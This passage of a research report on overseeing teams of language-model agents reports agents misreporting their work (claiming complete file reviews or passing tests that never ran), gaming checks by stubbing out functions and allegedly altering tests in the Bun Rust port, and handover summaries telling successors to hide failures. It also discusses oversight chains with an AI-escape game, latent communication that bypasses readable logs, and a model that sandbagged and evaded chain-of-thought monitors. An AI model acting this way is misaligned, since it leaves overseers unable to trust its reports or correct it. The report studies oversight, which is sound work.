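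The chief executive can ask for reports from further down, but this helps little unless she knows where to ask. If she reads seven of the 343 workers' reports at random, she has a 2% chance of picking the right one, and even that one may leave the fact out. Her overall chance of learning the fact rises only from 72.9% to 73.2%. Random checks are better for estimating how often managers leave things out than for finding a particular omission.

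Direct warnings from the workers would help much more. If a worker that sees something vital also alerts her directly 90% of the time, and the two channels fail independently, she misses the fact 0.27 × 0.1 = 2.7% of the time. But if each of the 343 workers raises a false alarm on one day in twenty, she gets about 17 false alarms a day. Because her attention is limited, managers would have to filter the alarms, and they could filter out the real warning too.

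The levels can also remove errors. If a worker makes a false claim, and the deputy and the manager each have a 50% chance of catching it, the claim reaches her only 25% of the time. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that errors spread less in teams with a lead agent. However, all these calculations treat the agents' mistakes as independent. Copies of the same model may well overlook the same thing, in which case a second reader catches few additional errors.

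### Chains of overseers

The figures also assume that every agent is trying to report honestly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones that try to outwit them. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a malicious flaw in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In another, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a company and the overseer tries to stop it.

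The players are rated on the Elo scale from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%. Each model has one rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it plays the overseer and the opponent in each game.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and checks the next one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed.

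For example, suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Suppose also that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The formula then gives these results.

| Number of checks | Overseer's rating relative to the opponent's | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
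|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 lower | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 higher | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 higher | 85% | 27% |

Four checks are better than either one or eight. If the game gave overseers no advantage, a single check would succeed 1% of the time, and adding more would only lower that chance.

Engels and colleagues estimate success rates for their own games of 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer. These estimates assume a general gap of 400 points and the best number of checks. The rate for debate was 51.7%, but the overseer in that game is a judge choosing between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing.

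Engels and colleagues tested only single checks, and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the checks are independent. They also told the models to be deceptive, which may not resemble deception that arises in training. Their chains also differ from a reporting hierarchy, because each system approves a stronger successor rather than summarising work for a superior. In Anthropic's team, the stronger model supervised the weaker ones. The larger gap in capability may be between the lead agent and the person who must judge its report.

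### Whether agents' reports are accurate

A report can be wrong without any intention to deceive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service about to be released. They used twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all the files for a task fitted into each model's context. The researchers also asked the agents to report what their review had covered, then checked the reports against records of the files the agents had opened.

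A file counted as covered if the agent or one of its subagents had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

An agent's claim that its review was complete is therefore unreliable. There were 366 complete reviews and 409 false claims of completeness, so even if agents had reported every complete review as complete, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

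In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them made complete reviews more common. But the models still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, and for the Claude models this share was higher than without subagents. One possible reason is that a lead agent accepts a subagent's claim without checking it and passes it on, which makes a false claim look more trustworthy. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

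These rates come from five demanding tasks that the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus, so they don't apply to agents' work in general. The rates also depend on a language model's judgment of what the reports claimed. The coverage figures are more reliable because they come directly from the records. A developer could attach similar figures to every report.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The agents' final reports referred to only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, because a typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

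Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the agent's original plan and with the log of what it did. When an agent followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log. This is close to the rationalisation that Critch and Krueger feared, but the measure only sorts actions into six types, such as reading and writing, so a report could match the plan on this measure and still be right about the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions about intent. *MCAIR* (2026) likewise defines a false report of completion as a mismatch with the record of the work, without assuming deliberate deception.

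Both studies show why Direction 16 needs records as well as reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing users the plan and the log alongside the agent's report, and marking claims, such as "all tests pass", that no action in the log verified. The marks would direct people to the part of the report that most needs checking, without requiring them to read whole logs.

### Reports written for other agents

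Many of the reports in an agent team are meant for agents rather than people. A subagent's findings go to the lead agent, and the Orchestrator reads its own ledgers. Such a report can be useful to an agent but inadequate for oversight. An agent about to write the next part of a program mainly needs to know the program's current state, while a person responsible for the result may also need to know that an earlier agent deleted a failing test to get it there.

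Mistakes can also affect the two kinds of reader differently. If an agent wrongly reports that the user has approved a payment, the user may notice the error, but another agent may make the payment. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the summaries that an agent writes for its successor when its context is full. Two AI readers confirmed that 0.1% to 1.3% of the summaries contained an authorisation that the records did not support, and 1.2% to 2.4% contained an unsupported restriction. They read only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so they may have missed other cases.

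Small rates add up over a long task. If each summary had an independent 0.1 to 1.3% chance of containing an invented authorisation, 2 to 23% of tasks with twenty handovers would have at least one.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* also cites an OpenAI report on training runs in which some summaries contained instructions for the successor agent to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. These summaries were written for another agent, but they would mislead whoever read the final report.

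Some agents barely respond to the contents of their summaries. According to *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), agents did better on web tasks when they had condensed notes from earlier attempts, but corrupting the notes or replacing them with irrelevant text made little difference. This resembles the failure of positive listening that Lowe and colleagues described in trained agents. Someone who corrected an error in such notes could not assume that the agent would behave differently.

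## What language-model agents send each other: English, protocols and internal states

In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent writes instructions to its subagents in English, and they reply in English. This took no special training, because language models learn from text that people wrote for other people and so already read and write human language. Developers who wanted a team could pass one model's output to the next as input.

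Critch and Krueger had expected that making machines' language this readable would take research. One of their proposals for Direction 14 was to train machines to keep their language close to human language. Training on human text mostly achieved this before there were any agent teams to oversee, and without it Cemri and colleagues could not have studied teams' failures by reading their traces. But the readability was a by-product. Developers used human text because it was plentiful and because customers wanted to write to their models in ordinary language, and neither reason requires anyone to keep the messages between machines readable.

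Agents can stop using ordinary English for several reasons. Training that rewards a team only for its results can cause language drift. Agents can also agree on compact codes for messages they send often, and developers can let them exchange internal states instead of words. Both the codes and the internal states could make communication much more efficient.

### An interview booked under Agent2Agent

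Besides a shared language, agents from different companies need ways to find one another, prove who they are and keep track of work that may take hours. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025.

*A2A protocol*, a guide from the software company Tyk, gives the example of a human resources agent that delegates the scheduling of a technical interview to a calendar agent. The human resources agent first fetches the calendar agent's Agent Card, a file that states what that agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends its request in a message. Google's specification requires the calendar agent's server to check the sender's credentials. The request becomes a task with its own ID. The calendar agent looks up free times with a calendar tool, makes the booking and returns it as an artifact, A2A's word for what a task produces. If the calendar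 agent needs another password during the task, it should change the task's state to "auth-required" and explain what is missing.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises essentially only the card, the task, the message and the artifact. A message can contain text, structured data, a web link or raw bytes, so these formats do not require it to be in a human language.

The main record is the task, which keeps its state, history and artifacts. Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* places this record on the server side, with the agent that does the work. An overseer in human resources could find out what her agent asked for, how the task progressed and which slot it got, but not that the calendar agent had searched only Thursday, or why. That search runs over a separate connection between the calendar agent and its tool, and A2A doesn't show outsiders an agent's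 tools, memory, model or plan.

The designers intended this. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles and explains that agents need not share "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies have good reason to want this opacity when their agents deal with another firm's, but it suits the single owner in ARCHES less well. If she runs both agents, she can keep internal records of both, though she has to arrange that herself.

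### Agora's negotiated formats

A2A specifies the outer structure of messages in advance. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), by Samuele Marro and colleagues, introduced Agora, in which agents work out the format of their messages themselves.

If the human resources agent and the calendar agent book hundreds of interviews, having a language model read and answer every request is wasteful. Under Agora, they can start in English and then write a protocol document that sets out how to phrase a booking request and what each part of it means. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains that the agents can turn this document into routines, which are ordinary programs that handle later requests without calling a language model. Messages refer to the document by its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. The agents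 can still use English for one-off or unfamiliar requests. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cut costs to a fifth of what they would have been with English alone.

A message such as "2026-10-14; 60; 2" means little by itself, but the agents have written a protocol document that defines its fields, and the hash shows whether an overseer has the right version. Kottur and colleagues, by contrast, had to work out their agents' codes afterwards. An overseer of Agora agents could also insist on approving each new protocol document before the agents use it, and so check one page instead of thousands of messages. This would take little effort and would apply Critch and Krueger's idea of a judge who tests whether messages make sense. However, an agent could still fill in a field wrongly after the document was approved.

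### Passing the cache instead of words

Latent communication leaves no such dictionary. To see what the agents exchange, we need to know a little about how a language model reads.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer, it computes two more lists for that token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then draws on their values. The model stores the keys and values for all the input and output so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

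When agents communicate by text, the sender produces one token at a time, and the receiver reads them all and builds its own cache from them. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) transfers information directly between the models' caches instead. A small model, the receiver, answers a multiple-choice question with help from another model, the sender. Both models read the question and build their caches. A network called a fuser then combines the two caches layer by layer and adds the result to the receiver's cache. For each layer, a learned gate switches this addition on or off. The receiver writes its answer using the combined cache, and the sender generates no text. Training changes only the fuser, not the two models.

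In one test, the written version took 1,596 milliseconds per question, and the helper spent 1,312 of them writing an 80-token analysis. The cache version took 445 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues also ran comparisons that show where the accuracy comes from. The table gives their results, averaged over four sets of questions, for a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters and a helper with 0.5 billion.

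| How the receiver answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| Alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| With a written analysis from the helper | 42.6% |
| With the cache of a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| With the helper's cache | 48.0% |

The receiver scored 5.4 percentage points higher with the cache than with the written analysis, but the pair that used text had no extra training, and training alone raised the receiver's score by 4.6 points. Most of the improvement appeared even when the cache came from a copy of the receiver, which has no information the receiver lacks. Using a different model as the sender added only the last 1.5 points.

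### LatentMAS and the systems that followed

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents communicate without words and do most of their reasoning without them too. Its planner, critic, refiner and solver all run on the same model.

The planner reads the question and its instructions. Normally a model converts its final internal state into a token and feeds that token back in to produce the next one. In LatentMAS the planner feeds the state itself back in, after a correction that makes it resemble an ordinary input. It repeats this for a few dozen steps, which Zou and colleagues call latent thoughts. The system then places a copy of the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, so that the critic continues as if it had processed the planner's input and generated the latent thoughts itself. The critic passes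 its cache to the refiner, and the refiner passes its own to the solver, which is the only agent that writes text.

Across nine sets of questions, these teams did 2.8% better on average than teams that used text. The advantage was 4.6% in a second arrangement, where three specialists reported to a summariser. The gain of up to 14.6% in the paper's abstract is over a single agent. The latent teams were about four times as fast and used 71% and 84% fewer tokens in the two arrangements. These token counts leave out the latent thoughts, which also take computation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest team with specialists wrote 495 tokens instead of 3,021. Zou and colleagues allowed each of its four agents at most 80 latent steps, and counting each step as a token would lower the saving from 84% to 73%.

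Zou and colleagues argue that an internal state can hold far more than a word. For the smallest of their Qwen3 models, a state is 2,560 numbers. If each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3²⁵⁶⁰ possible states. The model chooses each token from about 152,000, so writing out one state would take 2,560 × log 3 ÷ log 152,000, or about 236 tokens. This calculation gives a state's capacity under that assumption, but doesn't measure how much useful information the state contains.

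Agents that inherit one another's complete working memory hardly count as separate systems in ARCHES's sense, because so much passes between them. LatentMAS looks more like one model that receives new instructions three times. If so, an overseer can no longer oversee the agents by inspecting their exchanges and has to understand the model's internals, which ARCHES treats as a problem about single systems.

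Sharing caches this directly works only between compatible models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can use each other's caches as they are, while different models generally need a learned translation. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limited its experiments to agents on the same model for this reason. The fuser in Cache-to-Cache performs such a translation, but it requires both models to have read the same text, which agents with different jobs usually haven't.

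In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) dealt with this by sending a summary of what the receiver does not yet have. Their translator can also be much smaller. In early experiments, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache fuser when both models had read the same text. When the models had read different texts, it was 8.5 times as fast as written messages. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) introduced a method that needs no training, even between models of different sizes. It shortened the wait for the receiver's first token by a factor of up to 12.2.

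### Whether the receiver uses the message

A better score does not prove that the receiver used the cache's contents. In 2026, two groups tested whether it did by changing the message and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changed, a version of Lowe and colleagues' test for invented languages.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sender four made-up facts, such as that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel", and asked the receiver which of the four names went with a given word. The receiver could learn the answer only from the sender. With LatentMAS and an 8-billion-parameter model, the receiver was right in all 1,500 attempts. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, the receiver was right 24% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the receiver was given the cache from a different set of facts, about 64% of its answers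 followed that set.

They then used ordinary test questions, which the receiver could try to solve on its own. In the main family of models, giving the receiver the cache from a different question changed its accuracy by less than the gain of 2.8 percentage points that Zou and colleagues had claimed. On a set of medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiver did worse without a proper cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about.

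Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the released version of Cache-to-Cache passed on any private facts. This is less surprising given that the method was built for two models that read the same text. It is also consistent with how well the receiver did when paired with a copy of itself.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, reached a similar conclusion with smaller samples. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the right content. On GSM8K, the message lowered the score by one point, but a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.2, so the right content made a difference of 5.2 points.

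For questions that each agent could answer alone, then, accuracy is a weak reason to give up text, though speed is still a good one. The private facts matter more for oversight because they show that one agent can pass on information only it has, and that this information can determine what another agent does, without either agent writing it down.

### What an overseer could still read

Someone overseeing a LatentMAS team can read the question, the instructions to each agent and the solver's answer. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for the three agents before the solver. In this mode, each agent produces its latent thoughts as usual and also writes a reply in words, based on the same instructions and inherited cache. The next agent receives only the latent thoughts.

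This can help find mistakes. In one problem, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and a toy car costs four dollars. The refiner's written reply added the car's price to the doll's, and the solver made the same mistake, giving a total of 54 dollars instead of 50. Zou and colleagues checked 100 GSM8K answers by hand. The written reply was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

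They call the debug text a faithful probe for this reason, but the figures don't establish that. The same model with the same information will often get the same problems right or wrong, whether or not its words describe its latent thoughts. A fairer test would compare errors that depend on something found only in the latent thoughts. The check also doesn't show whether the text would be faithful if an agent had something to hide, because an agent solving school arithmetic has no reason to write one thing and pass on another.

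When agents communicate by text, the overseer can read the message itself in the log. The debug text only describes the message, so she has to trust it as she would any other report. She could test it by altering the cache, as Cheng and colleagues did, but she would need access to the running system and a specific suspicion to test.

She also has no easy way to notice if someone has tampered with a cache. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that she could use to check whether a cache was altered on its way between agents, but it wouldn't help her understand what the cache means. Fu and colleagues list the lack of explicit text as a possible benefit for privacy because it exposes less of the content, but it would also keep that content from the owner's auditors.

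### Readable text that isn't faithful

Plain English can also mislead. Smyth and colleagues' agents wrote clearly that they had reviewed every file when they hadn't. ARCHES also foresaw that machines might hide information in innocent-looking messages.

Most research on whether a model's words reflect what it is doing concerns a model writing for itself. Before acting, many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which developers can search for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Their group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that models reasoning in natural language may reveal an intention to misbehave, and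 that they can't complete sufficiently difficult tasks without writing their reasoning down. New training rewards or designs in which models reason in internal states could end this transparency.

Monitorability is a more modest aim than faithfulness. It requires a chain of thought to contain enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour, but not to describe everything that went on inside the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

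A similar argument applies to agent teams, and in one respect it is stronger. A single model can work out part of an easy task without writing anything, but when two agents are connected only by text, whatever one learns from the other has to be in the text, openly or in disguise. A complete log of their messages therefore contains everything that passed between them, though the messages may be false. Once the agents exchange caches, a log of the text is no longer guaranteed to contain everything.

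Some researchers doubted from the start that developers could rely heavily on chains of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers can't yet base a robust safety case on them. They would first have to establish what harm a model could do without writing down its reasoning, and future models would have to keep reasoning in text that people can monitor, or at least in a form that another model can translate.

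### Monitorability in late 2026

Monitorability has since declined, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The news site Forkast reports chain-of-thought control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

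OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would follow from the argument from difficult tasks. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging if the flags are based on the model's actions, but some of the decline could come from Astra revealing less if they are based partly on its chain of thought.

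Others were more worried. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which reports a "substantial" decrease at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably no longer do the job developers now rely on it for. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was among the authors who called the method fragile in 2025.

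Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which reportedly uses a looped transformer. This passes the model's internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen without words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it wants to preserve monitorability, but also that auditors need methods that look beyond the chain of thought.

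### Will agents go on writing to each other?

Developers could save time and money by moving away from text. In Fu and colleagues' timings, the helper's writing took more than four fifths of the total time. Agent teams use so many tokens that a method that eliminated even half of the messages between agents might be worth a lot. Looped transformers suggest that a leading developer will accept less readable reasoning for efficiency. The technical obstacles are also shrinking, since methods that worked only between identical models in 2025 had successors in 2026 that worked between different ones.

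Text, however, works between any two models, including future ones. Fu and colleagues train a separate fuser for each direction between each pair of models. Connecting ten models this way would take 90 fusers, and they describe more efficient training for larger groups as an open problem. Most commercial models are available only as services that accept and return text, so outside developers can't reach their caches. Even if the caches were accessible, companies that chose a protocol with opaque execution would be unlikely to share their agents' caches with one another.

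Text also makes debugging easier. Faults like those at Anthropic and Cognition would be much harder to fix if developers couldn't read the agents' messages. Once a team works well, its developer has less reason to keep using text that nobody reads, although an overseer may still need it in the rare case when something goes badly wrong.

The experiments don't yet show that a real agent team would benefit from sending internal states instead of text. Fu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on short questions with known answers, and Fu and colleagues leave long tasks with tools to future work. But the obstacles are weakest when one company runs many copies of its own model, because it has access to the caches, the copies need no translator, and no other firm has to agree. Text therefore seems more likely to be replaced inside a single owner's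 team, the case Direction 14 was written for, than between companies.

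## One engineer and about fifty workflows: the Bun port of 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had language-model agents translate it into another programming language in eleven days, adding about a million lines of code. He could not have read all the code in that time, so he needed other ways to check whether it was correct.

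The fullest account of the port is Sumner's own, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he is not a neutral source. But Bun's code is public, and outsiders have looked at the result.

The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers must state where to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If the program uses a piece after releasing it, or releases it twice, it can crash or open a security hole. Bun had many bugs of this kind. Rust's compiler, the program that turns Rust code into runnable software, rejects much of the code that causes them. Sumner thinks that without agents the port would have taken three engineers who knew Bun well about a year, and that his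 team would never have done it. At Anthropic's listed prices, the agents' work would have cost about $165,000.

### How the agents divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory had to last and put their answers in a second guide, which other agents reviewed. Sumner also read over both guides. In ARCHES's terms, the guides contain norms, though a person and a model wrote them in advance instead of deriving them from a theory.

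Each workflow was a loop that handed out tasks from a list. In most of them, one agent did a task, two others reviewed the result, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner used about fifty workflows over the eleven days, but at the peak he ran four at once, each with sixteen agents, for a total of about 64 agents.

| Stage | The agents' list of tasks | What revealed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
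| Translation | 1,448 Zig files | Reviewing agents |
| Compilation | About 16,000 compiler errors | The compiler and reviewing agents |
| First runs | Crashes in Bun's basic commands | Running the commands |
| Tests on one machine | Failing test files, from batches of about 100 | Bun's test suite |
| Tests on six platforms | 972 failing test files at first | The same test suite |

After a trial with three files, Sumner started the full translation, and within about two minutes the agents were disrupting each other, even though they were translating separate files. Unlike twenty translators who can't get in each other's way, the agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change, including other agents' work. ARCHES said that people overlook the problem of how much freedom each unit should have when they treat a fleet of agents as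 one. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project, since a copy for each agent would have filled the disk.

Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data, and Sumner writes that they needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide. He used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time, although the machine still crashed several times. Foster (2026) makes the general case for such limits in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Nobody can check every plan an agent might come up with, so he recommends enforcing the most important rules in a small separate mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides.

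### What the reviewing agents and the tests checked

The reviewers saw only the changes to the code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Yan found a similar arrangement useful at Cognition. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to another library for later use but released it immediately. The library would have used the released memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewer noticed the problem.

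Some evidence supports using more than one reviewer. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) examined agents as auditors of Rust code that connects to C and C++, a kind of code Bun also contains. The results of repeated audits only partly overlapped, and several audits together found more than any single one. So two reviews that find nothing are weak evidence that the code has no bugs.

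Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and some did so by replacing functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says that both problems stopped within a few hours. The workarounds were easier to spot because the agents explained them in English.

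The test suite was a much stronger check. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The tests are in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the tests already used for the Zig version could also check the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the port.

Sumner says the port skipped or deleted no tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics objected that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since changing a test is neither skipping nor deleting it. A change can also be legitimate. One test passed only if Bun gave up on a file nested 25,000 levels deep, and the Rust version failed because it could read the file. But somebody has to understand why a test failed before deciding whether to change the test or the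 program, and a count of passing tests doesn't show whether anyone did.

### What Sumner read himself

For most of the eleven days, Sumner watched the workflows and read their output for problems. When he found a mistake, he usually had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, to prevent similar mistakes later. Before accepting the port into Bun's main code, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands himself. This was sensible, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported passing tests it had never run.

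He also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guides, and he read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust side by side, though he doesn't say how much. The port added 1,009,272 lines, so to keep up he would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, for eleven days. At the busiest time the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Most of his confidence must have come from the tests and the reviewers, with his own reading partly a check on the reviewers.

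### What has turned up since

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

In one case, a single line both updated a list of files and checked the result. Zig's "assert" runs such a line in every version of the program. The agents replaced it with Rust's "debug_assert!", which does not run in the version that users get, so that version skipped the update. The program still worked in the developers' debug builds. Comparing the two lines side by side would not have helped much unless the reader knew this difference between the languages.

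Another regression reveals more about oversight. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. The placeholder was still there when Sumner accepted the port. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The agent's comment described the gap accurately and in plain English, but apparently nobody who read it acted on it.

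The count of 19 includes only what people had found and attributed to the port by July. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs*, an outside summary of code changes from 2026, lists 36 security issues that the project fixed in the week of the merge, but it doesn't separate the port's faults from older ones. Since the merge, the team has run eleven rounds of security review with Claude. It also tests the parts of Bun that read files by feeding them altered input around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about fifteen proposed fixes, which people review.

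There is good evidence that the new version handles ordinary use. Anthropic has shipped it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Prisma, a company that ran the port for its customers, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release. Prisma also warned that the translated code needed review and that the "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler can't guarantee correct memory use, still needed auditing. The parts that didn't yet follow Rust's usual style needed reworking, in pieces small enough for a person to reason about. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks.

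The first stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner accepted the port on 14 May, and Bun released version 1.4 fourteen weeks later, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). The release also included many new features, so the port didn't necessarily cause the delay. The 2,900 fixed issues in Bun's release notes aren't a count of the port's faults either.

Meanwhile, proposed changes were piling up. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests (changes waiting for approval) from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Even at five minutes each, a person would need another five and a half hours a day to keep the backlog from growing. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later found more than 5,000 open requests in total. He also counted about 15,800 changes by the bot in a month, compared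 with 790 by Sumner. Many of the requests may be duplicates or unimportant, but someone has to spend time checking that too.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study the supervision of robots call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. To estimate it, they divide the time a machine can be left alone by the time one check takes, and add one:

fan-out = time alone ÷ time per check + 1

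If an agent can work alone for thirty minutes and a check takes five, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7, because the person can check six other agents while one works alone. To supervise fifty agents at five minutes each, she would have to leave each one alone for 49 × 5 = 245 minutes, or just over four hours. For the 64 agents of the Bun port, the time alone would be five and a quarter hours.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that each agent needs attention exactly when the person is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied the control of several uncrewed aircraft and showed that queues and the effort of switching between machines lower the number. If our supervisor needs three minutes before each check to recall what the agent was doing, each check takes eight minutes in total. The fan-out then falls to 30 ÷ 8 + 1 = 4.75, so she can handle four agents instead of seven.

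Even without this delay, agents lose time queuing for a check. Suppose she has seven agents, and the time each works alone and the time each check takes vary randomly around the same averages of thirty and five minutes. If these times are exponentially distributed, a standard assumption in queueing theory, an agent waits about eight minutes on average for a check to start. On average, only about five of the seven agents are working, compared with six if the checks were perfectly timed.

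Sumner got around these limits by supervising loops instead of individual agents. With four workflows and five minutes for each check, each workflow would need to run unattended for only fifteen minutes between checks. As in any hierarchy, the levels below him multiplied the work he could direct.

The formula also assumes that five minutes is enough for a proper check. At the port's peak speed, 64 agents produced about 20 lines a minute each, so an agent left alone for half an hour would write about 600 lines. To read them in five minutes, the engineer would have to read about 120 lines a minute.

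It is also hard to say how long a language-model agent can be left alone. A supervisor can see that a robot is in trouble when it stops or strays from its route, but the agents that replaced functions with empty stand-ins seemed to be making excellent progress because the number of compiler errors was falling. The supervisor should set the interval between checks by how much damage the agents could do, but if they show no sign of trouble, she may set it by how long they can keep working.

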